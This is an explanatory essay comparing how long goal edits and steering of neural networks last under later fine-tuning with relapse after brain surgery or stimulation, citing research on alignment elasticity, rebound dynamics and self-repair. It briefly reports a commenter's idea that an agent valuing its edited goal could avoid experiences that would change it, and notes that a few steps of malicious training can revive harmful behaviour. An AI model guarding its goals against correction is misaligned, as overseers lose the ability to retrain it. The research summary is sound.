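# How long goal edits last in neural networks under later fine-tuning, compared with relapse after brain interventions

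## What a goal edit is, and what tolerance and relapse mean

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a very large set of stored numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program does something useful, such as continuing a text, moving a robot arm or finding a way through a maze. Some trained networks have goals in a modest sense: their actions lead to the same kind of outcome from many different starting points. A goal edit is a deliberate change to a network's internals that is intended to change that outcome, such as making a maze-solving program head for a corner instead of the food. A knowledge edit instead changes factual information, such as the city a chatbot gives as Australia's capital.

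Goal edits resemble an older medical practice in which surgeons treat conditions such as severe obsessive-compulsive disorder by destroying small areas of brain tissue or stimulating them with implanted electrodes. In some patients the benefit fades. The brain keeps learning after the operation, so it can adapt to the intervention or rebuild the old behaviour.

### The claim and the objection to it

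The comparison suggests that a network edit should outlast a comparable intervention in a brain if nobody changes the network's weights afterward, because no learning process works against the edit. The way companies release large language models gives this claim some support. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. After the freeze, the weights stay fixed and the model learns nothing from its conversations. A chatbot that recalls a user's name is reading stored text supplied as input, which doesn't change the weights.

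The argument rests on two premises: only learning can undo an edit, and a frozen network does not learn. The second is true almost by definition. The first is less secure, because other components of a frozen network sometimes make up for part of what a disabled component did (researchers call this self-repair). Even with fixed weights, a different input or a stored note can bring back behaviour that an edit seemed to have removed.

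The main objection is that most networks stay frozen only between training runs. Developers collect feedback and train new versions for release. Customers and people who download public weights train models further for their own purposes. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) note that companies rarely deploy a language model without further training after the first round. They found that later training can bring a behaviour back even when the edited weights hardly change.

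Continual learning, in which a system updates its weights while people are using it, would remove the interval too. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged in January 2026 that this had not arrived at scale for the most advanced models. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns of serious consequences for alignment research that assumes frozen weights, as the claim about goal edits does.

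The objection narrows the claim but doesn't refute it. Even when developers retrain a network every month, someone decides when it learns and from what data, whereas a surgeon cannot pause learning in a patient's brain. Whether control over training protects an edit depends on the kind of edit and on what the later training does to it.

### Weights, fine-tuning and steering

A network consists of units in layers, and each connection between units has a weight that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the next. The units' activity is a set of numbers called activations, which the network computes anew for each input and does not keep afterward. The weights persist between uses.

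Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. For a weight matrix W, the added weights form two thin matrices, B and A, and the network computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while B and A at a width of eight hold 65,536 in total, or 0.4 percent as many. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news outlet Transformer, compares the method to putting sticky notes on the pages of a cookbook. An edit to W remains in the weights after LoRA training, though the network may no longer show its effect.

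A weight edit writes a change into the stored numbers, where it stays until something changes them again. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and alters the activations while the network runs. To find a steering direction, researchers usually record the activations on two sets of inputs, one that brings out a behaviour and one that does not, and subtract one average from the other. Scaling the difference to length one gives a direction d. They can then add a multiple of d to the activations h at some layer, which strengthens the behaviour, or subtract a multiple, which weakens it. They can also remove whatever part of h already lies along d:

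h′ = h − d(dᵀh)

Here dᵀh is a single number that measures how far h points along d. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies steering as a local and reversible way to adapt a model, and full fine-tuning as hard to reverse.

Some steering can be turned into a weight edit. Suppose a layer computes its contribution as h = Wz, where z is the signal that reaches it. Removing a unit direction d from h gives Wz − d(dᵀWz), which equals (W − ddᵀW)z. An engineer can therefore store W − ddᵀW in place of W and stop intervening, as Glass and colleagues do in their experiments. The output is the same, but an operator has to apply steering on every run, while the edit needs no further action. Glass and colleagues note that an added constant cannot be stored in the weight matrix this way, because its size does not depend on z. *Transmuting prompts into weights*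 (2025) describes a continuum from volatile prompts through transient activation vectors to rigid weights, which fits the algebra better than a sharp division between steering and editing.

Some goal edits last only while they are being applied. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) edited π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, to find the features belonging to one goal word, then replaced them with the features of another word without changing the instruction. In one scene, the robot was told to fetch the bowl on the stove. With the swap in the first layer, it fetched the bowl on the wooden cabinet in 20 of 20 runs, and swaps of random features never had that effect. Results varied across six scenes,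 and the method worked less well at the sixth layer and not at all at the twelfth. A plain difference vector worked about as well as the feature swap. In every version, the researchers had to reapply the edit each time the robot's controller called the model, and it left no change in the weights.

### Redirecting a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network of 3.5 million weights that Langosco and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. The reward was a piece of cheese, which during training was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the experimenters later put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the empty corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split, three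 distances predicted which one the network took with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese". These were the distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the cheese to the point where the routes split, the latter measured both in a straight line and in steps. Mini and colleagues take this as evidence that the network has several goals and that the layout of the maze determines which one it pursues.

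About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of values that works as a rough map of the maze. By eye, the researchers picked out eleven channels whose high values moved with the cheese. To test whether these channels carry the cheese's position, they ran the network on one maze and replaced the eleven channels with their values from a run on another. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. This suggests that the channels carry the cheese's position along with some other information.

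The researchers then edited the network by setting one of its 32,768 activations, at a chosen spot in channel 55, to a high value, and the network often steered to the matching spot in the maze. They measured success as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct path to the target, which makes long and short paths comparable. Over all squares of 13-by-13 mazes, the figure was 0.647 for channel 55 alone and 0.695 for all eleven channels together. Over ten steps, a constant 0.647 gives about a 1.3 percent chance of reaching the target without a wrong turn, and 0.695 gives about 2.6 percent. Control also weakened the farther the target lay from the route to the top-right corner, so the old training goal still influenced the edited network.

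Moving the real cheese worked better than any of these interventions, so the network must have other cheese-seeking circuits that the researchers had not found. They call its goal representations "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". Redundancy matters for how long an edit lasts because an edit that changes eleven channels but misses others leaves parts of the old goal working, and later training could strengthen them.

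In a second intervention from the same work, Mini and colleagues took the network's activations with cheese in the maze, subtracted the activations without it, and called the result a cheese vector. Subtracting this vector during a run made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no measurable effect. If the vector represented how strongly the network seeks cheese, adding it should have had some effect. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which suggests that the intervention changed what the network detects rather than what it pursues. Both kinds of change can produce the same behaviour, so an experiment that reports only behaviour will not distinguish them.

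### Transplanting goals into a game-playing agent

The maze edits were all steering. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent?*, a write-up from a research training programme in AI alignment, tried steering first, then tried editing the weights when steering failed. The agent was a network of about five million weights, trained for a billion steps on Craftax. This is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and the agent was rewarded for many different achievements.

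The researcher began with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a given fact from a network's activations. The probes accurately predicted the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft and the next square it would interact with, but equally simple classifiers given only the game screen and inventory did just as well. The probes therefore found no extra information about goals in the activations, and steering with the probe directions did not redirect the agent.

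The second attempt had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the agent for 50 million steps under a new reward, with a penalty that kept the weights close to their old values. There were twelve such rewards, among them killing cows, making torches, mining coal and placing stone on water.
2. Rank the weights by how much they had changed, and transplant only the most-changed ones into the original agent.
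3. Measure how much of the new reward the patched agent collects, as an average over 1,000 games.

Transplanting 500 to 50,000 weights (0.01 to 1 percent of the total) was enough for the patched agent to match the fully fine-tuned one. Five fine-tuning runs on the same reward with different random seeds shared far more of their most-changed weights than expected by chance. The most-changed weights for related tasks, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, also overlapped. When the researcher transplanted the weights for two rewards together, the agent mostly pursued both.

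This is stronger but narrower evidence of control over goals than the maze result. The change is in the weights and needs no upkeep, and it brought the full performance of the fine-tuned agent. But the researcher doubts that it affected anything like a plan, and thinks it more likely that the agent has many separate reflexes, each tied to a situation, and that the transplant strengthened some of them. The experiment also didn't find a general slot where any goal could be written, since every new reward drew on something that already had a use in the original game.

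The fine-tuning took 50 million steps, a twentieth of the agent's original training, and produced the weights that made up the edit. A similar amount of training on the old reward might well undo the edit. Neither this experiment nor the maze experiment trained the network further after the edit, so they show that goal edits are possible but not how long they last.

### Tolerance, relapse, savings, suppression and erasure

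*Tolerance* is the loss of an intervention's effect while the intervention continues. For example, someone who drinks a cup of coffee every morning may find after a month that it no longer wakes them. *Relapse* is the return of the earlier behaviour after an intervention has ended or has worked, as when a person who quit smoking half a year ago starts again. Tolerance requires something that adapts during the intervention, so a steered network with frozen weights can't develop it. A network can still relapse if a later change, such as fine-tuning, brings back the earlier behaviour.

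*Savings* means faster learning of something that a person, animal or network had learned before and seemed to have lost. An adult who can no longer form a sentence in the French they learned at school will usually relearn it faster than a beginner learns it. The speed is evidence that some of the old learning survived, even though no test had shown it.

*Suppression* stops a behaviour from appearing, while *erasure* removes the internal structure that produced it. When an edited network no longer shows its old goal, observers cannot tell from its behaviour which of the two has happened. Researchers can test for savings, meaning faster relearning of something learned before. They train the edited network on the old behaviour, do the same with a comparable network that never had it, and count the steps each one needs. If the edited network needs far fewer, the edit suppressed the goal rather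 than erasing it.

### Stimulation and steering, lesion and weight edit

These terms come from work on brains and people, so applying them to networks requires matching brain interventions with network interventions. Brain stimulation can plausibly be compared to activation steering, since both act on passing signals and must be applied continuously. A surgical lesion, the deliberate destruction of a small piece of tissue, can plausibly be compared to a weight edit, since both change the structure once, with no further intervention.

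| Intervention | What it changes | What can learn meanwhile | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | Activations during a run | Nothing, while the weights are frozen | The operator stops applying it |
| Brain stimulation | Electrical activity | The whole brain, including the stimulated area | Someone switches off the device |
| Weight edit | Stored weights | Nothing, until the next training run | Further training, or a return to a saved copy |
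| Surgical lesion | Tissue | The rest of the brain | Nothing restores the tissue, though other areas may take over its work |

This pairing is provisional and weak in places. A lesion can only remove, but a weight edit can also add, as the Craftax transplant did, so the closest match to a lesion is an edit that deletes a direction or sets weights to zero. An engineer who has kept the original weights can undo any weight edit exactly, but a surgeon can't undo a lesion that way. Stimulation may leave lasting changes in the tissue, whereas steering a frozen network has no effect once it stops.

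Still, the comparison leads to testable predictions. If interventions weaken because of learning, steering a frozen network should keep working for as long as it is applied, while brain stimulation may lose its effect over months. A weight edit should keep its full effect until the network is trained again, then begin to resemble a lesion in an animal that is still learning. If edits to frozen networks lose their effect, or if edits survive heavy retraining that opposes them, then something other than learning determines how long an intervention lasts.

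## Theories of why a changed network or brain reverts

An invented network with only two weights is enough to show how an edited behaviour can come back. The network takes in a number x and outputs (a + b)x, where a and b are its weights. Its task is to return x unchanged. At the start a = 1 and b = 0, so a alone produces the output and b is a spare path. An edit then sets a to 0. The output becomes 0 for every input and stays 0 as long as nobody trains the network, because running it changes neither weight.

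Now suppose that a developer trains the edited network on its old task, always with x = 1. The loss is half the squared error, ½(1 − a − b)², and each training step adds 0.1 times the current error to both weights. At the first step the error is 1, so a and b each rise to 0.1 and the output rises to 0.2. Each step multiplies the error by 0.8, so after ten steps the error is about 0.11 and the output is about 0.89. The old behaviour returns, but a and b both approach 0.5 instead of their old values.

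The developer could try to protect the edit by holding a at 0. Then only b changes, closing a tenth of the gap at each step. The output reaches about 0.65 after ten steps and 0.89 after about 21. Freezing the edited weight slows the return but doesn't prevent it, because b can produce the same output. The maze-solving network that Mini and colleagues edited probably had other paths like b, since the eleven channels they changed did not account for all of its cheese-seeking.

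Reversion also depends on the training data. Each weight changes in proportion to the error times x, so examples with x = 0 restore nothing, however many there are. Examples with x = 0.1 do use the function, but so weakly that ten steps raise a + b only to 0.02. If the developer now wants an output of 0, the edited network makes no error, so training doesn't change the weights.

Large language models are rarely fine-tuned on data as unrelated to an edit as x = 0 is here, because many of their weights serve several functions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that even when fine-tuning on something harmless, such as maths tutoring, starts at right angles to the directions on which safe behaviour depends, it does not stay that way. The loss surface is curved, so the direction of training turns as the weights move, and the path bends into the sensitive directions. According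 to this analysis, the damage to safety grows with the fourth power of training time. This would follow if the drift into those directions grows with the square of time and the damage grows with the square of the drift. Doubling the training would then multiply the damage by 16. A trial run a tenth as long would do a ten-thousandth of the damage, so it could look harmless.

The result concerns the loss of safety training. A weight that drifts from its edited value does not necessarily return to its original one, so unrelated training could damage an edited goal without restoring the old one.

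### Elasticity and the size of the earlier dataset

The toy network reverted because the developer trained it on the old task. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a reason a language model might revert under much less specific training. They call this tendency elasticity and derive it from data compression.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, by giving likely words short codes and unlikely words long ones. A word with a predicted probability of one half costs one bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs ten. Training that improves the predictions also shortens the code, so Ji and colleagues treat a model as a single code for all the text it has learned from. They consider three datasets: the pre-training text D₁, the much smaller set of alignment examples D₂, and a still smaller set D₃ from later fine-tuning. Let k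 be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂. As D₃ begins to grow, their theorem gives

change in fit to D₂ ≈ (k / c) × change in fit to D₁

where c is a constant. If a developer pre-trains a model on 2 trillion words and aligns it on 200 million, k is 10,000. With c = 1, the fit to the alignment examples would change 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pre-training text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end: the same force stretches the weak spring a long way and the stiff one hardly at all.

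The constant c is unlikely to be 1, however. Ji and colleagues assume in their proof that the probabilities of different texts follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are far more likely than the rest. They derive a c of about α², where α sets the shape of the distribution, and they assume that α is large. If α is 10, c is about 100, and the factor of 10,000 falls to about 100. They name the choice of distribution as the main limitation of their theory.

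The sign of their measure of fit is also inconsistent. They define the measure as a constant minus the compressed length per symbol, so it rises when compression improves, but they interpret a rise as a deterioration. The theorem is therefore more reliable for the relative size of the two changes than for their direction.

A more serious problem is that the proof assumes the model compresses all the datasets jointly, so the probability of any continuation is an average over the datasets, weighted by size. Suppose a refusal follows a dangerous request 1 percent of the time in the pre-training text and 100 percent of the time in the alignment examples. If the pre-training text is 10,000 times as large (k = 10,000), the average is 1.01 percent, so the aligned model would almost never refuse. Real aligned models refuse often because developers train them in stages, and the alignment stage reduces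 error only on the alignment examples.

When training happens in stages, an earlier dataset can affect later learning only through the weights it leaves behind. Whether the toy network trained on its first task for a hundred steps or a million, a + b would end very close to 1, and the network would be equally easy to retrain. Longer pre-training may well leave more traces in a large network, such as additional circuits for the same behaviour. The amount of pre-training would then matter, but the theorem doesn't establish that it does.

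Ji and colleagues also tested for elasticity experimentally. They fine-tuned models on three equal portions of a dataset and saved a copy after each portion. Training later copies on the answers of earlier ones produced a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. For Llama 2 7B, the gap was wide on a set of general instructions (0.159 against 0.202) and negligible in one comparison on a set of truthfulness questions (0.1719 against 0.1721).

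In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 desirable examples (positive film reviews or safe answers), then on 100 to 2,000 undesirable ones. Models trained on a larger number of desirable examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster before levelling off. The early fall was steeper in larger Qwen models and in copies of TinyLlama with more pre-training. Reversing the order, with undesirable reviews first, gave similar results.

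These experiments show that a fine-tuned disposition can vanish quickly, but they don't separate a pull towards the pre-training text from the effect of the last round of data, which in every case trained the model towards the opposite of the round before. The comparison of model sizes has another weakness, because a larger model may learn any new data faster. The TinyLlama comparison tests the theory more directly, although a copy with more pre-training also differs in its abilities.

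*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the idea to single training examples. It identifies examples with large gradients, where the aligned model's predictions differ greatly from the fine-tuning targets, as the most likely to cause reversion. The toy network behaves the same way because its weights change in proportion to the error, regardless of the sizes of past datasets.

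### Rebound and driving force

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives how one small step of fine-tuning changes S, the probability that a model gives an aligned answer. Here, "aligned" can refer to any behaviour that a judge can recognise.

In the simplest case the whole answer is a single token, which is roughly a word. Let u be the model's probabilities for the different tokens when its answer is aligned, v its probabilities when the answer is not aligned, p the frequencies of the tokens in the training data, and η the step size. Then

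ΔS ≈ η · S(1 − S) · [ (u − v)·p − SΣuᵢ² + (1 − S)Σvᵢ² ]

The product (u − v)·p is the *driving force*. It is positive when the training data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its other answers. The other two terms in the brackets are the *rebound force*, which depends only on the model's current probabilities. It usually lowers S when S is high and raises S when S is low. A gating factor, S(1 − S), multiplies the terms in the brackets. It is largest when the model is undecided and close to zero when the model is nearly certain.

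This form of the equation assumes that training can adjust each token's score independently (an identity kernel). In a real model, training on one example also changes the answers to similar questions, so the full equation includes a matrix K that measures how strongly examples affect one another. For longer answers, it adds up the effects at every position and weights each by the probability that the model produces the same words up to that point, so the opening words tend to count most.

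Suppose there are only two possible answers, one aligned and one non-aligned, and an edit has raised S to 0.9. If a developer then trains the model on the non-aligned answer alone, the driving force is −1, the rebound force is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, and the gating factor is 0.09, so S falls by 0.162η in the first step. If the training data instead contain both answers in equal numbers, the driving force is zero but the rebound force is still −0.8, so S falls by 0.072η.

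Reversion requires training data that differ from what the edited model already does. If the data match the model's own outputs, then p = Su + (1 − S)v. Because no token is both aligned and non-aligned, the driving force becomes SΣuᵢ² − (1 − S)Σvᵢ², which is the rebound force with its sign reversed. The two forces cancel, so S does not change. This holds for any K, because the full single-token equation depends on the difference between the model's probabilities and p, which is zero here. With a finite sample of its own outputs, the model would still drift slightly at random, but it would not revert on average.

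With only two possible answers, the expression in brackets reduces to 2(q − S), where q is the share of aligned answers in the training data. S moves towards q, and the model's state before the edit does not appear in the equation. The rebound force therefore pushes the model away from its present state, but not specifically towards its original one. Whether the old goal returns depends on whether the new data favour it.

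The gating factor also means that a deeper change does not always revert faster. In the same example, training on the non-aligned answer lowers S by 2ηS²(1 − S), which peaks at 0.296η when S = ⅔ and falls to 0.020η when S = 0.99. A nearly complete edit would therefore start to revert about fifteen times more slowly than one at S = ⅔. Huang and colleagues write that strongly aligned states are more reversible. In this example, that is true of the rebound force but not of the rebound force multiplied by the gating factor. Ji and colleagues did observe a faster fall after longer alignment training, so either a two-answer model omits something important or their models were not close enough to certainty for the gating factor to matter.

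### Reversal in experiments

Huang and colleagues tested the equation's qualitative predictions on models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They first taught the models to follow instructions, using the public dataset Alpaca. They then trained each model on a behaviour and then on its opposite, with 8,192 examples for each stage. When they switched to training on unsafe answers, safety fell quickly to its starting level, however long the safety training had lasted. Models that had learned to give harmful advice also lost most of this misbehaviour after a few steps of training on good advice.

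They also tested the role of variety. If a model always refuses in the same words, Σuᵢ² is 1, and if it chooses evenly among ten refusals, Σuᵢ² is 0.1. The rebound force should therefore be stronger after training on uniform answers. To vary this, they prepared four sets of safe answers to the same dangerous requests:

- one fixed refusal;
- ten stock refusals;
- ordinary safe answers written by another model;
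- the same answers rewritten in ten styles, such as poetic or technical.

Safety declined faster in later training when the set was less varied, even among models at the same level of safety. This suggests that a goal edit would last longer if it changed behaviour across many kinds of response instead of installing one stock response.

The same ordering appeared when the later training used Alpaca, a dataset unrelated to safety. Huang and colleagues regard this as a way to isolate the rebound force, because unrelated data should produce little driving force. But they had already trained the models on Alpaca before the safety training, so the later stage returned the models to data that had shaped their starting point. Instruction-following examples may also favour complying over refusing. In a language model, both forces involve quantities too large to measure, and the researchers describe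 their experiments as showing consistency with the theory, not as measuring the forces.

### Rehearsal priming

A model can return to its old value of S without returning to its original state, because u and v may have changed. Suppose an untrained model gives an aligned answer with probability S = 0.5, and divides its aligned answers evenly among ten tokens and its non-aligned answers evenly among ten others. Fine-tuning then makes one aligned token more common, and later training brings S back to 0.5 but leaves that token as half of the aligned answers. Training on the token now raises S about four times as fast as it did the first time, because the driving force has grown from 0.1 to 0.5 and the rebound force offsets only a small part of that increase.

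Huang and colleagues call this faster return *rehearsal priming*, which is a form of savings. To test for it, they trained models on a behaviour for different numbers of steps, then reversed the training until the behaviour was back at its starting level (to within half a percentage point for safety and for the sentiment of film reviews). When they trained the models on the original behaviour again, it came back faster the longer the first stage had lasted. This held for safe answers, harmful advice, and both positive and negative reviews.

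Some effects of the safety training remained after the behaviour reverted. In one run with the model Gemma 2 2B, the average log-probability per token of the safe training answers was −1.38 before any safety training. It was −1.15 after 128 steps of safety training and a full reversal of the behaviour, and −1.04 after 1,024 steps and a full reversal. In the 1,024-step case, a typical token of those answers was about 40 percent more likely than at the start, although the model behaved no more safely. The trend was less regular for harmful advice, where the test had only 44 questions.

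The elasticity theory does not explain these traces, because a pull towards the pre-training state would not by itself make them depend on how long the first stage lasted. The traces are consistent with behaviour disappearing quickly while its traces fade much more slowly. This can help developers, who may be able to restore an edit that later training has undone with little further training. But the same effect can bring back an unwanted goal, and Huang and colleagues warn that a few steps of malicious training can revive harmful behaviour in a model that looks repaired.

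Their theory assumes that K stays roughly stable, which they consider reasonable for fine-tuning on limited data but not for pre-training. It also leaves out interventions that work directly on a model's internal representations. For both reasons, it does not cover a goal that a network acquired during pre-training and that an engineer removed by deleting a direction from the weights.

### Homeostatic regulation and opponent processes

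Brains can counteract an intervention even when no new experience favours the old behaviour. Many neurons keep their average activity close to a set level through a process called *homeostatic regulation*. For example, a neuron that receives less input for hours or days can become more sensitive to the input that remains.

In a simple model, a neuron's firing rate equals its sensitivity times its input. With a sensitivity of 1 and an input of 10, the rate is 10. An electrode halves the input to 5, so the rate drops to 5. Over the following days the neuron develops tolerance, meaning that its sensitivity doubles and the rate climbs back to 10 while the electrode is still on. If someone then switches the electrode off, the input returns to 10 while the sensitivity is still 2, so the rate jumps to 20 and stays elevated until the sensitivity comes back down.

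In 1974 the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed a comparable mechanism for emotions, known as *opponent-process theory*. An event that causes a strong feeling sets off process A, which rises and falls with the event. A triggers process B, which has the opposite effect, builds up slowly and outlasts the event. The person feels the difference, A minus B. Repeating the event strengthens B but leaves A much as it was.

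Suppose A is 10 whenever someone takes a drug, and B is 2 for a new user and 8 for a habitual one. The new user feels a pleasure of 8 and, when the drug wears off, a discomfort of 2. The habitual user feels a pleasure of only 2, followed by a discomfort of 8. The theory uses one mechanism to explain why a drug's effect fades with repeated use and why stopping becomes unpleasant.

Both theories explain why an intervention might lose its effect (tolerance), but not why a particular goal would return (relapse). A neuron can regain its average firing rate without regaining its role in an old habit, and an unpleasant after-effect doesn't determine which goal a person will pursue to escape it.

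### A reward source that survives the edit

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has a theory of the brain that suggests why a particular goal would return. As the magazine Asterisk describes it, he divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, can do little of use at birth and learns throughout life. The steering part is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution fixed most of its workings, and it changes far less than the neocortex. It supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning part.

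A person can feel ashamed in front of a respected colleague, even though the steering part has no concept of one. Byrnes's explanation is that certain circuits in the learning part, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the steering part is about to do. A circuit that predicts an innate shame response comes to react to whatever learned ideas usually precede that response. This links innate signals to ideas that evolution could not have built in.

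If this is right, a treatment that changes a learned desire but not the steering part leaves the source that trained the desire in place. Suppose a treatment cuts a person's learned liking for cake from 1 to 0, but each slice still produces an innate reward of 1. If each slice closes a tenth of the gap between liking and reward, the liking returns to about 0.65 after ten slices, by the same arithmetic as in the toy network with *a* held at 0. If the treatment instead removes the innate reward and leaves the liking at 1, the liking falls to about 0.35 after ten slices and keeps falling with further slices (though animal studies of extinction suggest that this may be new learning on top of the old, not erasure). In a system that keeps learning, an edit to the reward source should therefore outlast an edit to the learned desire.

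Byrnes draws a similar distinction for future AI systems that learn continually, as brains do. *My AGI safety research*, a review of his work in 2025, places the reward function "upstream" of a system's desires. He considers planting a desire directly in such a system and hoping that it survives later learning, but he worries that this clashes with continual learning and remains unsure how to solve the problem. He also has doubts about changing the reward function, because giving an AI a version of human social instincts might work only if the system runs at human speed and lives in a human society where no one has too much power.

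A surviving reward source can rebuild a desire only if the person or system meets the reward again. Someone who no longer likes cake may stop eating it, so the innate reward is no longer triggered. A commenter on *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* argues that even if a system's design tends to make its values drift, its present behaviour may work against the drift. An agent that values its edited goal could avoid experiences that would change that goal. This gives an edit some protection when the agent chooses its own experiences, but much less when someone else chooses the training data.

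The theory is largely untested, and none of the studies described here removed a goal and watched an innate reward rebuild it. Asterisk cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain as evidence. The study found a disproportionate share of the distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, and an elaborate innate steering part would need such variety. Young songbirds provide more direct evidence that brains produce their own teaching signals. Some of their dopamine neurons respond to how closely a sung note matches the song of an older bird. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals and the learned song stays as it is. A brain can apparently suspend one kind of learning for a while, which is similar to freezing a network but on a smaller scale.

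### Predictions for frozen networks, retrained networks and treated brains

Some of the theories apply only to networks and others only to brains, so several of the predictions below depend on an analogy.

| Theory | Frozen network | Retrained network | Treated brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning from errors, as in the toy network | The edit stays | The old behaviour returns if the data exercise it and some path can still produce it | Practising the old behaviour brings it back |
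| Elasticity | The edit stays | Most further training favours the pre-trained behaviour, more so after longer pre-training | By analogy, lifelong habits outweigh a short treatment |
| Rebound and driving force | The edit stays | Behaviour moves towards the new data, and a behaviour learned before returns faster | By analogy, relearning is faster than first learning |
| Homeostatic regulation | The edit stays | No effect, unless training includes a target for the level of activity | The effect fades while the treatment continues and overshoots when it stops |
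| Opponent process | The edit stays | No effect | The effect fades with repetition, and stopping brings the opposite feeling |
| Surviving reward source | The edit stays | The old goal returns if training still uses the old reward | The old goal returns as the person meets the old rewards |

Under all of these theories, an edit to a frozen network should not fade with use, because reversion requires a lasting change in something, such as a weight, a neuron's sensitivity or the strength of process B. Self-repair starts over in every run, so it cannot make an edit fade over weeks of use.

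Retraining experiments can distinguish between the theories about networks. A developer could train an edited model on a large sample of its own answers. If Huang and colleagues are right, the edit should last, apart from random drift. If elasticity is a general pull towards the pre-trained state, the old behaviour should begin to return. The elasticity theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, though, because it assumes that the new data are independent of the old. Another test would retrain the edited model on the same tasks with either the original reward or one that suits the edited goal. If the old goal returned only under the original reward, the reward source would be the better explanation. If it returned under both, the cause would have to be something the edit had left in the weights.

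In patients, the timing and setting of a relapse could help distinguish these theories. Regulation of neural activity should weaken the effect of stimulation whether or not the patient encounters old temptations. A surviving source of reward should have little effect in hospital and more once the patient returns home to the people and places connected with the old behaviour. Switching off a stimulator is another test, because homeostatic and opponent processes should then make symptoms temporarily worse than before treatment. A frozen network shows no such overshoot when steering ends.

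Opponent-process theory explains little about a surgical lesion, because a lesion is a single event rather than a repeated one. If the benefit of a lesion fades over months, regulation in the surviving tissue and renewed learning are more likely explanations. The closest network counterpart to a patient who relapses this way is an edited model that developers retrain on user feedback during deployment, because the users' approval would act as a reward source that the edit left untouched.

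## Interventions on frozen networks

A frozen network can offset part of an edit immediately, without learning anything. Most of the evidence comes from *ablation*, in which researchers disable one component of a running network, without changing any weights, and observe how the network's output changes. They replace the component's output with zero (zero ablation), its average over many inputs (mean ablation), or its output on an unrelated input (resample ablation).

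Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. A layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and an MLP, which processes each word position separately. At the end, the network rescales the total and turns it into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. Because the total is a sum, researchers can calculate each component's *direct effect*, the amount it adds to the correct token's logit.

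If nothing else in the network changed, ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 would lower the logit by 0.5. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure compensation as the departure from this expectation:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has compensated for 60 percent of the loss.

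### The Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed this kind of compensation in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. They gave it sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Certain heads supply the name, but when the researchers disabled them, other heads supplied it.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a model with 7 billion weights from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and ablated each layer in turn by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than before, which they called the Hydra effect.

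Late MLP layers compensated differently. They lowered the logit of the most likely token in the intact network, and lowered it less after an ablation. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, so its ability to compensate for missing components did not come from dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that ordinary training occasionally breaks a component and so favours networks that still work without it, but they did not test this.

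### Noise, rescaling and erasure

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. Over a million tokens, many heads in Pythia-1B showed self-repair, and so did heads in other models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the repair overcompensated, and the model predicted the next token better without the head. Rushing and Nanda thought a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all this, and they identified two that contribute.

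The first is the rescaling step at the end, called LayerNorm. The network divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's size. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the network divides by a smaller number S′, which amplifies everything that remains. If no other component responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

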